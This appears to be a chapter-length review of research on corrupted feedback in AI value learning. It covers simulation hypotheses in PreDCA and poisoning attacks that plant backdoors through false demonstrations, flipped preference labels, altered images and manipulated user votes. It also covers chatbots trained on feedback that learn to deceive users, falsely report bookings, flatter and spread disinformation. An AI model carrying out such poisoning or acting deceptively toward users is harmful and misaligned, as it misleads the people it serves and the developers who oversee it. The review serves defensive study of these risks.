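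The preference for simplicity creates another risk. Describing real physics and everything that has happened so far takes a great deal of information. The hypothesis that another intelligence is simulating everything the machine observes may be simpler. Under this hypothesis, the simulator created the machine, so the machine would serve the simulator's goals. This can go wrong even if no simulator exists, as long as the hypothesis fits the observations and carries enough weight to change what the machine does.

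The first version of PreDCA dealt with this by discarding any hypothesis whose precursor was clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI system. That requires a reliable way to classify minds, and Kosoy had no concrete plan for one.

Kosoy later argued that the classifier might be unnecessary. The machine and the user live in the same world and observe each other closely, so if they start from compatible assumptions, they should reach compatible beliefs. Any hypothesis that convinces the machine would then have to make sense to the user too, and would include the user in close contact with the machine. This is still a conjecture. It may also require the machine and the user to have similar goals, which would make the argument circular, because the design is meant to give them similar goals.

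A revised rule for finding the user counts every agent within a set causal distance and rejects any hypothesis that has no such agent or more than one. One objection was that a simulator could slow the signals between the machine and the user until the simulator was closer to the machine than the user was. Kosoy answered that a simulation must reproduce the user's reactions to the machine, or the machine's observations would rule it out. A slight delay would still leave the user within the set distance. But a simulation might contain only a crude imitation of the user, which the machine would not recognise as an agent. Kosoy agreed that this case needs more work.

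Critics also doubted that any procedure could exclude every harmful hypothesis from so many. Kosoy compared the task to cryptography, where protocols can resist every attack in an enormous space as long as their assumptions hold. A large number of possible attacks therefore doesn't by itself make defence impossible, but PreDCA doesn't yet have a comparable security proof.

Two further problems arise even without an attacker. First, the underlying theory can treat running a computation as good or neutral but never as bad, although people would want to prevent some computations, such as a simulation of someone in pain. Second, once the machine is confident that it has identified the user and the goal, it defers to the user only as far as the inferred goal requires. If that inference is wrong, the user has no way to correct it.

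By 2023 Kosoy had renamed the design Physicalist Superimitation, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* presents it as a hypothesised protocol. In *Vanessa Kosoy’s Shortform*, Kosoy also considers giving an AI an "atheist prior", which would exclude simulation hypotheses. Engineers would first need to know which simulated worlds are likely and what their creators might want, and Kosoy thinks this could be very difficult in practice. She still expects that such a method could make a full superintelligence easier to align than an AI restricted to narrow tasks.

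### When the person's values have changed

A perfect channel transmits corrupted values as accurately as genuine ones. If propaganda has persuaded the residents that they want a car park, every post may be authentic and every trusted answer sincere, and a learner that passes all the tests in earlier sections will still build the car park.

Machine-learning systems often behave well on familiar inputs and badly on unusual ones, and human judgement may have the same weakness. A well-meaning AI searching for what people want most could accidentally find situations in which their judgement fails. It might offer them entertainment that they can't put down, or answer a sincere question with an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

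Rival AI systems could do the same on purpose, and they would have an advantage over any defender. An attacker can easily check whether the target has started to behave as the attacker wants. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a reliable test for that. Cutting a person off from outside contact would stop the manipulation but also prevent the person from learning.

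One reply is that people can check their quick reactions by reasoning slowly. This helps, but quick reactions and slow reasoning can also fail together, as when a person reasons carefully towards a conclusion they already find attractive. A more philosophical reply is that a person's values can't be mistaken, because they are the standard for judging mistakes. Yet most people would distinguish values someone formed through experience and reflection from values the same person acquired through a brain injury or a cult, even if they now defend both equally.

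Designers could instead have the AI follow what a person would want after careful thought in a safe environment. The AI must then work out what the person would conclude, which is harder to observe than what they want now. Kosoy treats corrupted judgement as another kind of corrupt state, so the advisor's caution is the main protection. PreDCA's cut-off date excludes any manipulation by the AI, but it does not help if an older recommender or a political campaign had already changed the user's values.

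### Several people, each with a learner

A learner may also have a reason to corrupt the evidence that reaches somebody else's learner. Ward's *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* describes two people who prefer different mixes of two vaccine types. Each has an AI that makes vaccines, and both AIs can observe the preferences both people state. One AI can also poison the person the other AI serves, who then gives no feedback. The other AI has to act without that guidance, which may suit the attacker.

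To remedy this, Ward proposes a shared value prior, an assumption built into each AI that all people want similar things. The other person's statement then becomes evidence about the AI's own user, so silencing that person destroys that evidence.

Suppose an AI gets a reward of 10 for making the type its user prefers and is 60% sure that this is type 1. It believes there is an 80% chance that the other person's stated choice matches its user's preference. Listening to that choice raises its expected reward from 6 to 8, so if silencing the other person would bring a benefit of 1, the AI does better to listen. But once the AI is 90% sure of its user's preference, a single contrary statement would not change its decision. Listening then no longer raises its expected reward, so the AI gains by silencing the other person.

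When a reader raised this objection under the post, Ward accepted it and suggested that the AI might stay uncertain for longer if it treated preferences as changing over time. Another reader noted that in a large population, the AI might need to hear from only a limited number of people before it had little to lose by manipulating the rest. The assumption of shared values may also be false, in which case the AI would draw wrong conclusions from everyone it listens to. Because the assumption makes other people's preferences more informative, it could encourage an AI to interrogate people.

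Readers also questioned Ward's definition of manipulation as influencing a person's actions in a way that leaves that person worse off. The definition excludes helpful advice, but it may count nearly all public communication as manipulation, because almost any message to a large group will leave somebody worse off.

Ward also proves a limit on what anyone can learn from a person whom others might be manipulating. If a manipulator can make the person behave in any way, and doesn't care which kinds of people behave in which ways, the person's behaviour reveals nothing about their preferences. This holds even if no manipulation takes place, as long as the observer can't tell whether it has. An observer who knows something about the manipulator can still learn a little. If some kinds of people are easier to manipulate into a certain behaviour than others, seeing that behaviour is evidence about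 which kind of person is being manipulated.

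## Experiments with poisoned demonstrations, labels and votes

Researchers have measured how much damage an outsider can do by adding records to a dataset, without manipulating anyone. They usually train one system on genuine records and another on the same records plus some false ones, then compare how the two behave. The attacker's powers vary between experiments, from contributing whole demonstrations to only voting on a chatbot's replies.

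### False demonstrations

Most IRL research assumes that demonstrators mean well, even if they make mistakes. *Exploiting Demonstration Vulnerabilities* (Alipanah and Pant, 2025) tests what happens when some demonstrators are malicious, and *Vulnerabilities in Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Demonstrations* (Alipanah, 2025) gives the full account. The attacks targeted maximum-entropy IRL, a common method that describes each demonstration by a list of features, such as the number of steps spent in each kind of place. The method averages these features over all demonstrations and infers a reward function that would lead a learner to produce the same averages.

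An average gives every demonstration equal weight, however strange it is. Suppose a share $\delta$ of the demonstrations is false, and let $V_E$ and $V_A$ be the average true reward collected in the genuine and the false ones. If the learner matches the averages exactly, its own true reward is

$$V = (1-\delta)\,V_E + \delta\,V_A$$

The attacker therefore does the most harm by contributing the worst demonstrations that will go unnoticed. In the experiments, the attacker knew the true reward function and the expert's behaviour. It computed the demonstrations with the lowest true reward, subject to their average features staying within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's.

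The main test used CliffWorld, a small grid in which the direct route to the goal runs beside a cliff. The reward was +10 for reaching the goal, −1 for each step and −10 for falling off the cliff. Each demonstration lasted ten steps, and each training set held 1,000 demonstrations. When 10% of the demonstrations were malicious, the learner's average reward fell by about 10, from roughly 16. Demonstrators who acted at random within the same distance limit had to supply about half of the data to do similar damage.

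The distance limit matters as much as the share of malicious data. The table gives approximate rewards from Alipanah's charts for training sets that were entirely malicious, and what the formula predicts from them for sets that are 10% malicious.

| Allowed distance $\varepsilon$ from the expert | Reward with only malicious demonstrations | Predicted reward with 10% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 15 |
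| 1 | 0 | 14 |
| 2.5 | −25 | 12 |
| 5 | −60 | 8 |
| 10 | −80 | 6 |

The 10-point fall occurs in the bottom row, where the attack is barely concealed. A ten-step demonstration that scores −80 must spend most of its steps in the cliff, and anyone who watched a recording would see that something was wrong. At a distance of 0.5, where the imitation is close, 10% of malicious demonstrations should lower the learner's score by less than one point. Alipanah and Pant likewise report that close imitation limits the damage even when the malicious share is high. The attack is a serious threat to systems that collect demonstrations from strangers without inspecting them, but even rough checks make it much less dangerous.

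The attack did less harm in Four Rooms, a larger grid with milder penalties and demonstrations of 50 steps. At a distance of 10, entirely malicious data lowered the reward to about −25, compared with −80 in CliffWorld. A few bad steps have less effect on the features of a long demonstration.

Alipanah also made a preliminary attempt to detect malicious demonstrations by training a neural network to compress each demonstration into a few numbers, without labels showing which ones were malicious. Plots of those numbers partly separated the malicious demonstrations from the expert's, though less clearly in CliffWorld, where the attack did more damage. Replacing the plain average with one of the robust estimates from the theory of false records is another option, but it was not tested.

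### Flipped preference labels

An attacker can poison preference data without writing a word, because swapping a record's label reverses what it teaches.

In many of the experiments, the attacker plants a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase or topic. Backdoors suit an attacker who controls few records because genuine prompts rarely contain the trigger phrase. Even if only 1% of the records in the file are false, nearly every record with the phrase is false. The file of town plans had the same weakness, because only 100 of its 10,000 comparisons involved wheelchair access.

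Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr showed in 2023 that poisoned preference labels could plant a backdoor in a model trained with RLHF, making it comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger appeared. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (2024), Junlin Wu and colleagues flipped labels to make a reward model favour or disfavour outcomes chosen by the attacker. In the most extreme case, poisoning 0.3% of the data made the attack succeed every time. The best attack method varied with the kind of data, and existing defences gave only limited protection.

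*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) found that poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to attack DPO, whereas attacks on PPO needed at least 4%. PPO is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that optimises a language model against a separate reward model. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 21 models and found that larger models were not inherently harder to poison.

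### Why a few flips can be enough

These early results showed that attacks using a small number of false labels could work, but did not explain why. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* explains this for DPO on log-linear models, which score each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. During training, each record moves the weights along the difference between its two answers' features.

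Flipping a label changes the overall push on the model by the same vector, $\beta v$, whatever the model has learned so far. Here $v$ is the difference between the two answers' features, and $\beta$ is a setting that controls how closely DPO keeps the model to its starting point. The change is constant because the weights for the two possible labels always add up to 1. For the model that already scored answer X three points above answer Y, a record favouring X pushed with a weight of about 0.05, and a record favouring Y pushed the opposite way with a weight of about 0.95. Flipping a label from X to Y removes the first push and adds the second, a total change of 1. If the model had been undecided, both weights would have been 0.5, giving the same total.

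Training settles where the pushes from all the records balance. To make it settle at a different point, an attacker can calculate the push $g$ that the genuine records would exert there, then look for flips whose vectors add up to $-g$. The simplest case is the earlier example of 100 labellers, 70 of whom chose the first answer. Suppose the attacker wants the model to score both answers equally. At that point every record pushes with a weight of 0.5, so 70 against 30 leaves a net push of 20. Each flip removes 1, so the attacker needs 20 flips, which matches the direct calculation.

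Real records push in many directions at once. No flip can change the push by more than $2\beta$, so an attack needs at least $\lVert g \rVert / 2\beta$ flips, where $\lVert g \rVert$ is the length of $g$. Whether that many are enough depends on how closely the flips align. A hundred equal flips have a hundred times the effect of one if they all push the same way, but only ten times if they are at right angles to one another. A defender can therefore rule out any attack with $K$ flips if the genuine records push hard enough at the attacker's target and the available flips are weak and point in different directions.

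Finding the smallest set of flips is computationally hard in general, so the paper develops two approximate search methods. To test them, the researchers flipped some comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, calculated the model those flips would produce, and used the methods to try to recover the flips from that model. With seven flips hidden among 50 comparisons, both methods found all seven, and the faster one took about a seventh of a millisecond. Larger tests used ten hidden flips among 401 comparisons.

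These tests show that an attacker can search quickly, but not that a harmful target usually takes few flips to reach, because the researchers built every target from a small set of flips. The fixed vector is also specific to log-linear models. In an ordinary neural network, the effect of a flip changes during training, so an attacker would have to estimate it.

A malicious annotator might be able to succeed with even fewer false labels. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, consider an annotator who can choose labels but cannot change the prompts or answers. When a reward model is a weighted sum of fixed features, the labels affect training only through a total. Each comparison adds or subtracts the difference between its two answers' features, depending on the label. Two sets of labels with the same total produce the same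 reward model, so the annotator can choose the set with fewer false labels.

Suppose that the two town plans in each comparison differ only in parking, by one space in some comparisons and by ten in others. One false label on a ten-space comparison changes the total as much as false labels on ten one-space comparisons. Real features are less regular, but a dataset with far more comparisons than features allows many such substitutions. Kusaka and colleagues turn the search for the smallest set of label flips that has the same effect into an optimisation problem that standard software can solve. They applied this method to existing attacks, and it reduced the number of flips most when the dataset had few features and many comparisons.

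Extra data usually makes an estimate more reliable, but here it also gives the attacker a wider choice of labels to falsify. The theory assumes that the attacker can set the proportion of labels favouring each answer to any value, even one that requires a fraction of a vote. A real annotator can cast only whole votes, so they would have to round the solution and might miss the target.

### Discarding the comparisons that matter most

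Yang, Xu and Lai, who found the fixed vector, also use it for defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026). The vector's length does not depend on which answer the label favours, so a developer can calculate how much damage each flip could do without knowing which labels are false. Their method scores each comparison by this length. If the attacker can flip at most $K$ labels, the method removes the $K$ comparisons with the highest scores before training. A gentler version keeps every comparison but gives the high-scoring ones less weight.

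If 50 of 1,000 comparisons have a score of 2 and the rest have a score of 0.2, an attacker who flips the 50 strongest can shift the average push by up to 0.1. If the developer removes those 50 first, the attacker must flip weaker ones, and the largest possible shift falls to about 0.01.

But the removed comparisons may have been genuine, and losing them also changes what the model learns. In this example, the paper's general limit on the effect of losing them is 0.11, which brings the guaranteed limit on the total effect to about 0.12, while the attack could have an effect of at most 0.1 without the defence. The same problem arises beyond this example because the general limit always includes the combined scores of the removed comparisons, which also set the worst case without any defence. The method is worthwhile only if the actual effect of losing the comparisons is well below its limit,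 as it would be if the remaining comparisons gave the model much the same information as the removed ones.

In experiments on three preference datasets, Yang and colleagues found that removing high-scoring comparisons helped most when the attacker had concentrated on them. Reducing their weight instead gave a smoother trade-off between resisting attacks and keeping useful data. Adding a penalty for moving far from the starting model also limited the attack, but it pulled the model away from what it would have learned from clean data. The developer must also guess $K$, and a cautious guess means discarding genuine data even when nobody has attacked.

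### Poison at more than one stage

A developer who tests each dataset separately can still underestimate an attack. Language models usually learn from example answers before they learn from preferences, and the two datasets may come from different suppliers. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* tested the effect of false records in both datasets on four models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. The attack planted a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests when a trigger phrase appeared.

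The example answers included 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. Replacing 2% of these, about 90, with harmful answers to triggered prompts gave the backdoor a success rate above 90%. Preference training on clean data, with either DPO or PPO, then reduced that rate to almost zero. A developer who checked the model at this point would probably conclude that the backdoor was gone.

Although the backdoor was inactive, the earlier poison made the next attack easier. On the smallest model, an attacker who only flipped DPO labels had to flip 2% of the preference pairs for complete success. If the attacker had also replaced 0.5% of the refusals, about 22 examples, flipping 1% of the pairs was enough for nearly complete success. In PPO training, flipping 5% of the preference labels had little effect by itself but reactivated a backdoor planted earlier in 2% of the refusals.

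One likely reason is that PPO trains on answers the language model itself writes. A corrupted reward model can give high scores to harmful answers, but the language model cannot learn from those scores if it never produces such an answer. The poisoned examples make those answers more likely to appear. This would also help explain why PPO was harder to attack in earlier experiments than DPO, which learns directly from the answers in the file.

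PPO also lets developers interrupt the attack by fitting the reward model to one dataset and taking the prompts for training the language model from another. The reward model may have learned to reward harmful answers to triggered prompts, but if the second dataset never contains the trigger, PPO won't train the language model to respond to it. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* used the same poisoned data for both purposes, so it did not test this protection. The protection would probably work best when the trigger is an odd phrase, because a common topic would appear in clean prompts too.

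### A preference learned but not acted on

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who offers developers a dataset that contains a backdoor but also improves their model's score on a public test, which gives them a reason to adopt it. When models learned from example answers, 2% to 10% of which were poisoned, the backdoor worked in 82% to 100% of trials. Some attacks on preference data, by contrast, have worked poorly.

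The same approach worked much less well with DPO. The researchers poisoned 10% of the preference pairs so that the model would express hostility towards AI whenever a prompt touched on the subject. The rate of hostile answers rose from 1% to 30% in Pythia-2.8B and from 1% to only 7% in Qwen2.5-7B. Both models' helpfulness scores improved, so a developer would still have had a reason to use the data.

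Yet both models had learned the false preference. Qwen gave the hostile answer a higher probability than the neutral one in 1.3% of the poisoned pairs before training and 99.6% afterwards. For Pythia, the figures were 6.5% and 98.7%. But on new prompts, both models usually wrote something other than a hostile answer.

DPO trains a model to widen the gap in likelihood between two answers, which it can do by making the answer labelled worse less likely. Suppose a model would write the neutral answer once in 1,000 attempts and the hostile one once in 100,000. If training cuts the neutral answer to once in a million, the hostile answer is now ten times as likely as the neutral one, but the model will still almost always write a third answer. Wu and colleagues suggest that DPO's reliance on relative preference may explain their result, though they ran each configuration only once.

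*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* achieved complete success by flipping 2% of DPO labels, but its attack had a different aim from the one that produced the weak result. It used a fixed phrase to turn refusal into compliance, which a model can do with little new knowledge. The less successful attack needed the model to recognise a broad topic and give an unprompted opinion about it. Success rates from different studies are therefore weak evidence of which training method is safer unless the attacks have similar aims.

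Wu and colleagues also tested filters on the poisoned example answers. One looked for prompts that another language model predicted poorly, since crude tampering often produces odd text. With a threshold that rejected up to 5% of genuine records, it caught 2.8% of the poisoned ones in one task and none in the other two. The poisoned prompts were fluent and, on average, more predictable than the genuine ones.

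The other filter trained a model on the data and then flagged records that still fitted badly. It failed even more completely, because the poisoned records fitted better than the genuine ones. They all followed the same simple pattern, which the model learned quickly. The robust method of Mandal and colleagues also drops the records that fit worst, and it could fail in the same way when no genuine record covers the trigger. In two of the three tasks, a filter that flagged the best-fitting records would have caught nearly all the poison. An attacker who expected such a filter could vary the false records to make them harder to learn, so the reversed filter would need to be tested against such an attacker.

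### False records with correct labels

Checking whether labels are correct would expose many of these attacks, if a developer could afford it, but Jian and Yang (2026) show in *DPOison-VL* that it would not expose all of them. They attack models that answer questions about images. A poisoned record might contain a photograph of a blue car, a question about its colour, and a correct preference for the answer "blue" over "red". The attacker changes only the photograph's pixels, each by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255.

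The attacker adjusts the pixels until training on the photograph of a blue car pushes the model in nearly the same direction as training it to call red cars blue. This requires a copy of the starting model, which is realistic when a developer builds on a publicly released one. The trained model makes the mistake on ordinary photographs, so the attacker doesn't need to add a trigger later.

The table compares several attacks on Qwen3-VL-2B, a model with about two billion parameters. It shows the share of unaltered test images on which the trained model gave the attacker's answer.

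| Attack | Trump identified as Biden (2% poisoned) | Red car called blue (5% poisoned) | Red traffic light called green (2% poisoned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Random changes to images | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Flipped labels | 83.8% | 64.0% | 98.5% |
| Calculated changes to images, correct labels | 79.8% | 66.5% | 98.0% |

The calculated changes did almost exactly as much damage as flipping the labels. The genuine training set held about 12,300 preference pairs, so 2% is roughly 250 poisoned pairs. The trained models still performed normally on general tests and recognised real blue cars. A larger model was harder to attack on the traffic lights but easier on the cars, which again suggests that size alone does not reliably protect a model.

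Jian and Yang describe the altered images as hard for people to detect. They base this on standard image-similarity measures and the judgement of another AI model, so the claim still needs a test with human reviewers. The attack also teaches a model false facts about pictures, which is easier to measure than a change in its estimate of what people want.

Tamper-evident data tracking detects only changes made after a record is submitted. Each contributor signs a record when submitting it, and the database stores a code calculated from that record and the previous record's code. Anyone who later changes a label must recalculate every code that follows, which the developer can detect by comparing the latest code with a copy kept elsewhere. Tracking would expose an intruder who flips labels in a stored file, as in several of the experiments above. It would not expose a malicious annotator who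 signs false labels, or a supplier who submits altered photographs with correct labels. It can still help after an attack, because a developer who traces one false record to its source can remove everything else from that source.

### Attackers who can only prompt and vote

The attackers described so far could all write or alter training records. An ordinary chatbot user can only choose a prompt and mark the model's reply as good or bad. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can be enough to teach a model something false.

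The attacker first needs the model to state the falsehood at least some of the time. To do this, the attacker writes a prompt that makes the model about equally likely to give a true statement or a chosen false one. The attacker then votes for the false statement whenever it appears and against the true one. Votes have the most effect when both statements are about equally likely, because approving a statement the model was already certain to give changes its behaviour little. If the developer later trains on the votes, the model may repeat the falsehood to people who ask an ordinary question without the attacker's prompt.

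In a separate check of the first step, GPT-5 produced the chosen statement in 43% of trials, close to the ideal of 50%. The researchers then retrained a different model, Zephyr-7B, which is openly available and has seven billion parameters. They used 2,000 records, of which 10% were poisoned and the rest came from an existing dataset of ordinary feedback. They trained the model with KTO, a method related to DPO that learns from single votes instead of comparisons.

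One test was an attempt to convince the model that an invented animal was real. The table shows how often the model chose the false statement over the true one when a question included both.

| What the attacker could do | False statement chosen |
|---|---|
| Nothing (before the attack) | 5% |
| Prompt and vote | 51% |
| Prompt and vote, with the eventual question included in the prompt | 65% |
| Write training records directly | 97% |

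Random guessing between two options would give 50%. The simpler attack therefore took the model from nearly always right to roughly chance, and the better version made it choose the falsehood more often than the truth. Only the attack with direct access to the records made it consistently wrong. The model's score on a standard test of general knowledge barely changed, so a routine check of its abilities would have missed the attack.

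Attacks on other subjects gave similar results. The share of false financial headlines that the model accepted rose from 34% to 81%. After an attack that favoured insecure code, the model chose the insecure version in 53% of two-option questions and wrote insecure code in 60% of its own solutions.

The attack was far weaker when the model had to state facts in its own words. With direct access to the records, the attacker could make the model assert the invented animal's existence in 93% of open answers. With prompts and votes alone, training sets of up to 5,000 records had almost no such effect, even when 40% of the records were poisoned. In a preliminary test with 10,000 records, half of them poisoned, the false claim appeared in 16% of answers. Hillel and colleagues think the code attack did better because the model could already write insecure code and training only had to make it favour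 such code, whereas the claim about the animal was new information that contradicted what the model had already learned.

DPO was again harder to attack. With the same data, the effect was 11% on two-option questions, measured against the original model, and 5% on open answers. This is much smaller than the 65% in the table, although Hillel and colleagues call it comparable to the KTO result. The experiment still shows that the weakness is not unique to KTO.

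The most worrying finding is that, in the test with financial headlines, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned records and much less on their share. One hundred poisoned records still produced a success rate of 73% when mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. If this held at any scale, having many honest users would do little to protect a popular service.

This is probably because the ordinary records concerned other subjects, so the attacker's votes were the only evidence on the point, as with a backdoor. If thousands of residents voted on answers about the park and the car park, their votes should counteract the attacker's, and the attacker would need a number of votes in proportion to theirs. Such votes are therefore most dangerous on obscure subjects, where a few hundred records can be all the developer has. This remains a prediction, because the experiments did not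 include a contested question.

These tests left out several features of a production system. The attacker's records were simulated interaction logs, and the genuine feedback came from a finished dataset rather than from people using the model at the time. A real company may use only a small sample of its users' votes, combine them with paid annotators' judgements, limit how much one account can contribute, or test a retrained model for particular errors. Any of these measures could stop an attack that worked in the experiments. But a real attacker could open many accounts and keep voting through several rounds of retraining. The largest models retrained in the 2025 and 2026 experiments described here had about eight billion parameters. Extrapolating from them to the strongest current systems is guesswork and could overstate or understate the risk, although GPT-5's behaviour suggests that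 better models follow the attacker's prompt more reliably.

Few of the defences against flipped labels work against this attack. The votes are authentic and the replies are genuine output from the developer's own model, so tamper-evident tracking has nothing to detect. Limits on each account would make the attack harder only if the attacker could not easily open more accounts. A more specific rule would be to ignore votes on any reply whose content the user had supplied in the prompt. Hillel and colleagues did not test such a rule, and it would also discard honest votes from people who paste in their own writing for the model to improve.

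## Experiments in which the learner influences its own feedback

An outsider who wants to mislead a chatbot through votes must first get it to write a falsehood. The chatbot's replies can mislead its developers without this step, because the chatbot already writes every reply that people vote on. If some misleading replies earn more approval than honest ones, training will make the misleading ones more common, even if nobody intends it.

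A learner can corrupt its feedback in three ways. Suppose the town's system earns a point whenever a resident reports being satisfied. It could alter the record, by changing a stored answer from "dissatisfied" to "satisfied". It could alter what people say, by telling residents that the park has opened when it hasn't. It could alter what people want, by showing residents car advertisements until they sincerely prefer a car park. Residents who kept copies of their answers could expose an altered record, and anyone who visited the site could expose the lie about the park, but neither check would reveal that residents' wishes had changed.

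### Chatbots that learn from simulated votes

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on votes can lead a chatbot to alter what people say. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model with eight billion parameters, and had other language models play the users. They trained the chatbot over several rounds on the simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, using KTO, the method from Hillel and colleagues' voting attack.

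| Setting | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for something harmful the user wanted to do, such as taking drugs | To encourage the user and even give practical advice |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning an error that the user couldn't see | To report a successful booking, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | A good experience after the user took the risk | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users took it |
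| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In all four settings, the researchers measured the chatbot's behaviour and the votes it earned. Nobody tampered with the stored votes. The advice on risky choices also changed what simulated users did, but the researchers had decided in advance how those users would react afterwards. The experiment therefore can't show whether a chatbot would change what real people want.

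Few people in therapy would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers repeated that setting with a mixed population. Most users rewarded good advice, and a minority rewarded such encouragement. The background text hinted that people in this minority were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while advising everyone else appropriately. It still did so when the minority's background text differed in a way that didn't hint at gullibility.

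Having only a small share of vulnerable users offers little protection, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a thumbs-up counts as 1 and a thumbs-down as −1. If 2% of users reward encouragement, a chatbot that gives everyone good advice averages 0.96, one that encourages everyone averages −0.96, and one that tells the two groups apart averages 1. The last chatbot's 0.04 advantage over the first comes entirely from conversations with vulnerable users, and other users' votes don't penalize it. A planted backdoor with a rare trigger phrase survives among clean records for the same reason, and Williams and colleagues point out the resemblance.

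The researchers tried two remedies, the first of which was to mix ordinary safety data into each round of training. Even when this made up 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. But it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests, so a developer could have concluded that the problem was solved. Even without the added data, these tests were poor at detecting the problem. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot's scores for sycophancy and toxicity matched those of the original model.

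The other remedy used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions tested was clearly best. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped inventing successful bookings and instead steered users away from booking, for instance by questioning a trip to New York because of the weather. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed much of the plainly harmful material, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter let through.

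The researchers also asked a chatbot from the therapy setting to write out private reasoning before replying. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so a developer reading this reasoning might not recognise the problem.

Williams and colleagues ran their experiment without real users, partly because it could have harmed them. They argue that their result matters as long as a few real people vote in this way and the chatbot can recognise them.

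### When the model can't tell users apart

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, tested what happens when vulnerable users are hard to recognise. They trained the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to hold supportive conversations with simulated users, and used each user's emotional reaction as the reward. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the researchers varied the share of such users from none to half.

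The models then responded to 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other members decide who was at fault. The original model took the poster's side in 34% of the cases where the forum had blamed the poster. This figure rose by three to four percentage points for every ten percentage points of validation-seeking users in training. With no such users, it stayed at 34% to 36%.

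The models still distinguished between posters who were at fault and those who weren't about as well as before, but they sided with both more often. Asking for honesty hardly reduced this effect. In models trained with about a quarter or half validation-seekers, support for posters at fault rose by 13 points on average, and by 11 points when the poster had asked to be told if they were wrong.

When Zhang and colleagues stated each user's goal during training, the model mostly targeted particular users, as in the therapy experiment. It sided with users seeking validation at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and sided with other users less often than the original model did. The information a model has about its users therefore affects who is harmed. Hiding personal details may prevent targeting, but it can lead the model to flatter everyone, though more mildly.

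The researchers also replaced the emotional reward with a rating from another language model that was not given the user's goal or the emotional score. The gap between training with half the users seeking validation and training with none seeking it shrank only from 17 to 13 points. The rating model still read the users' replies, so users' pleasure at being told they were right probably influenced its ratings.

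Six usable models had been trained for empathy by other developers. When posters who were at fault asked for honesty, five of the six also sided with them more often than their base models did. This evidence is weaker because the models differed from their base models in many ways. Zhang and colleagues had predicted the effect in two of the models and found it clearly in only one.

Flattery is also a problem when paid raters supply the feedback. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how flaws in human preference data can lead a model to favour agreement over accuracy. This concern became public in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an overly agreeable version of GPT-4o.

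A model can also mislead an audience that isn't looking for reassurance. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%, while vote share rose by 4.9% and disinformation in the campaigns by 22.3%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. These increases in misleading content occurred even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. The experiments measured how audiences responded and how misleading the messages were, so they too concern what people say and do rather than lasting changes in what they want.

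### Training on real users' reactions

Companies have since trained models on real users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with Meta's chatbot, whose users can put a heart on a reply. About one reply in a thousand receives one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined its score with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. They then compared three versions of the chatbot in live use, with at least a million prompts each.

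The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more hearts than the version with no weight on them, or about 128 per 100,000 replies instead of 100. Its helpfulness score was 16% lower. The version with a third of that weight received 9.7% more hearts and scored 4% lower on helpfulness.

The model got more hearts partly by saying goodbye. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average reply to receive one. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the version with the most weight on hearts, which sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when a user's messages were unclear. That version also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Every extra heart came from a real user, so the record was authentic, but the experiment didn't measure whether people got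 what they wanted from the conversation.

Meta was more cautious with its social chatbots. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) relied mainly on trained annotators' comparisons because user signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. They used only two of those signals, whether people continued the conversation and whether they gave a thumbs-up, and only to select example replies for training. They consider using such signals in reinforcement learning an unsolved problem.

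Even so, one of their models exploited its reward model. The reward model rated version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time on conversations from real users, but only 43.7% of the time on internal conversations. In a live test, a measure of active users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a large gap between the two preference rates as a warning and tries to keep both below 65%. The internal conversations are therefore a useful check, but the aim is still engagement, which might rise even if users later regretted the time they spent.

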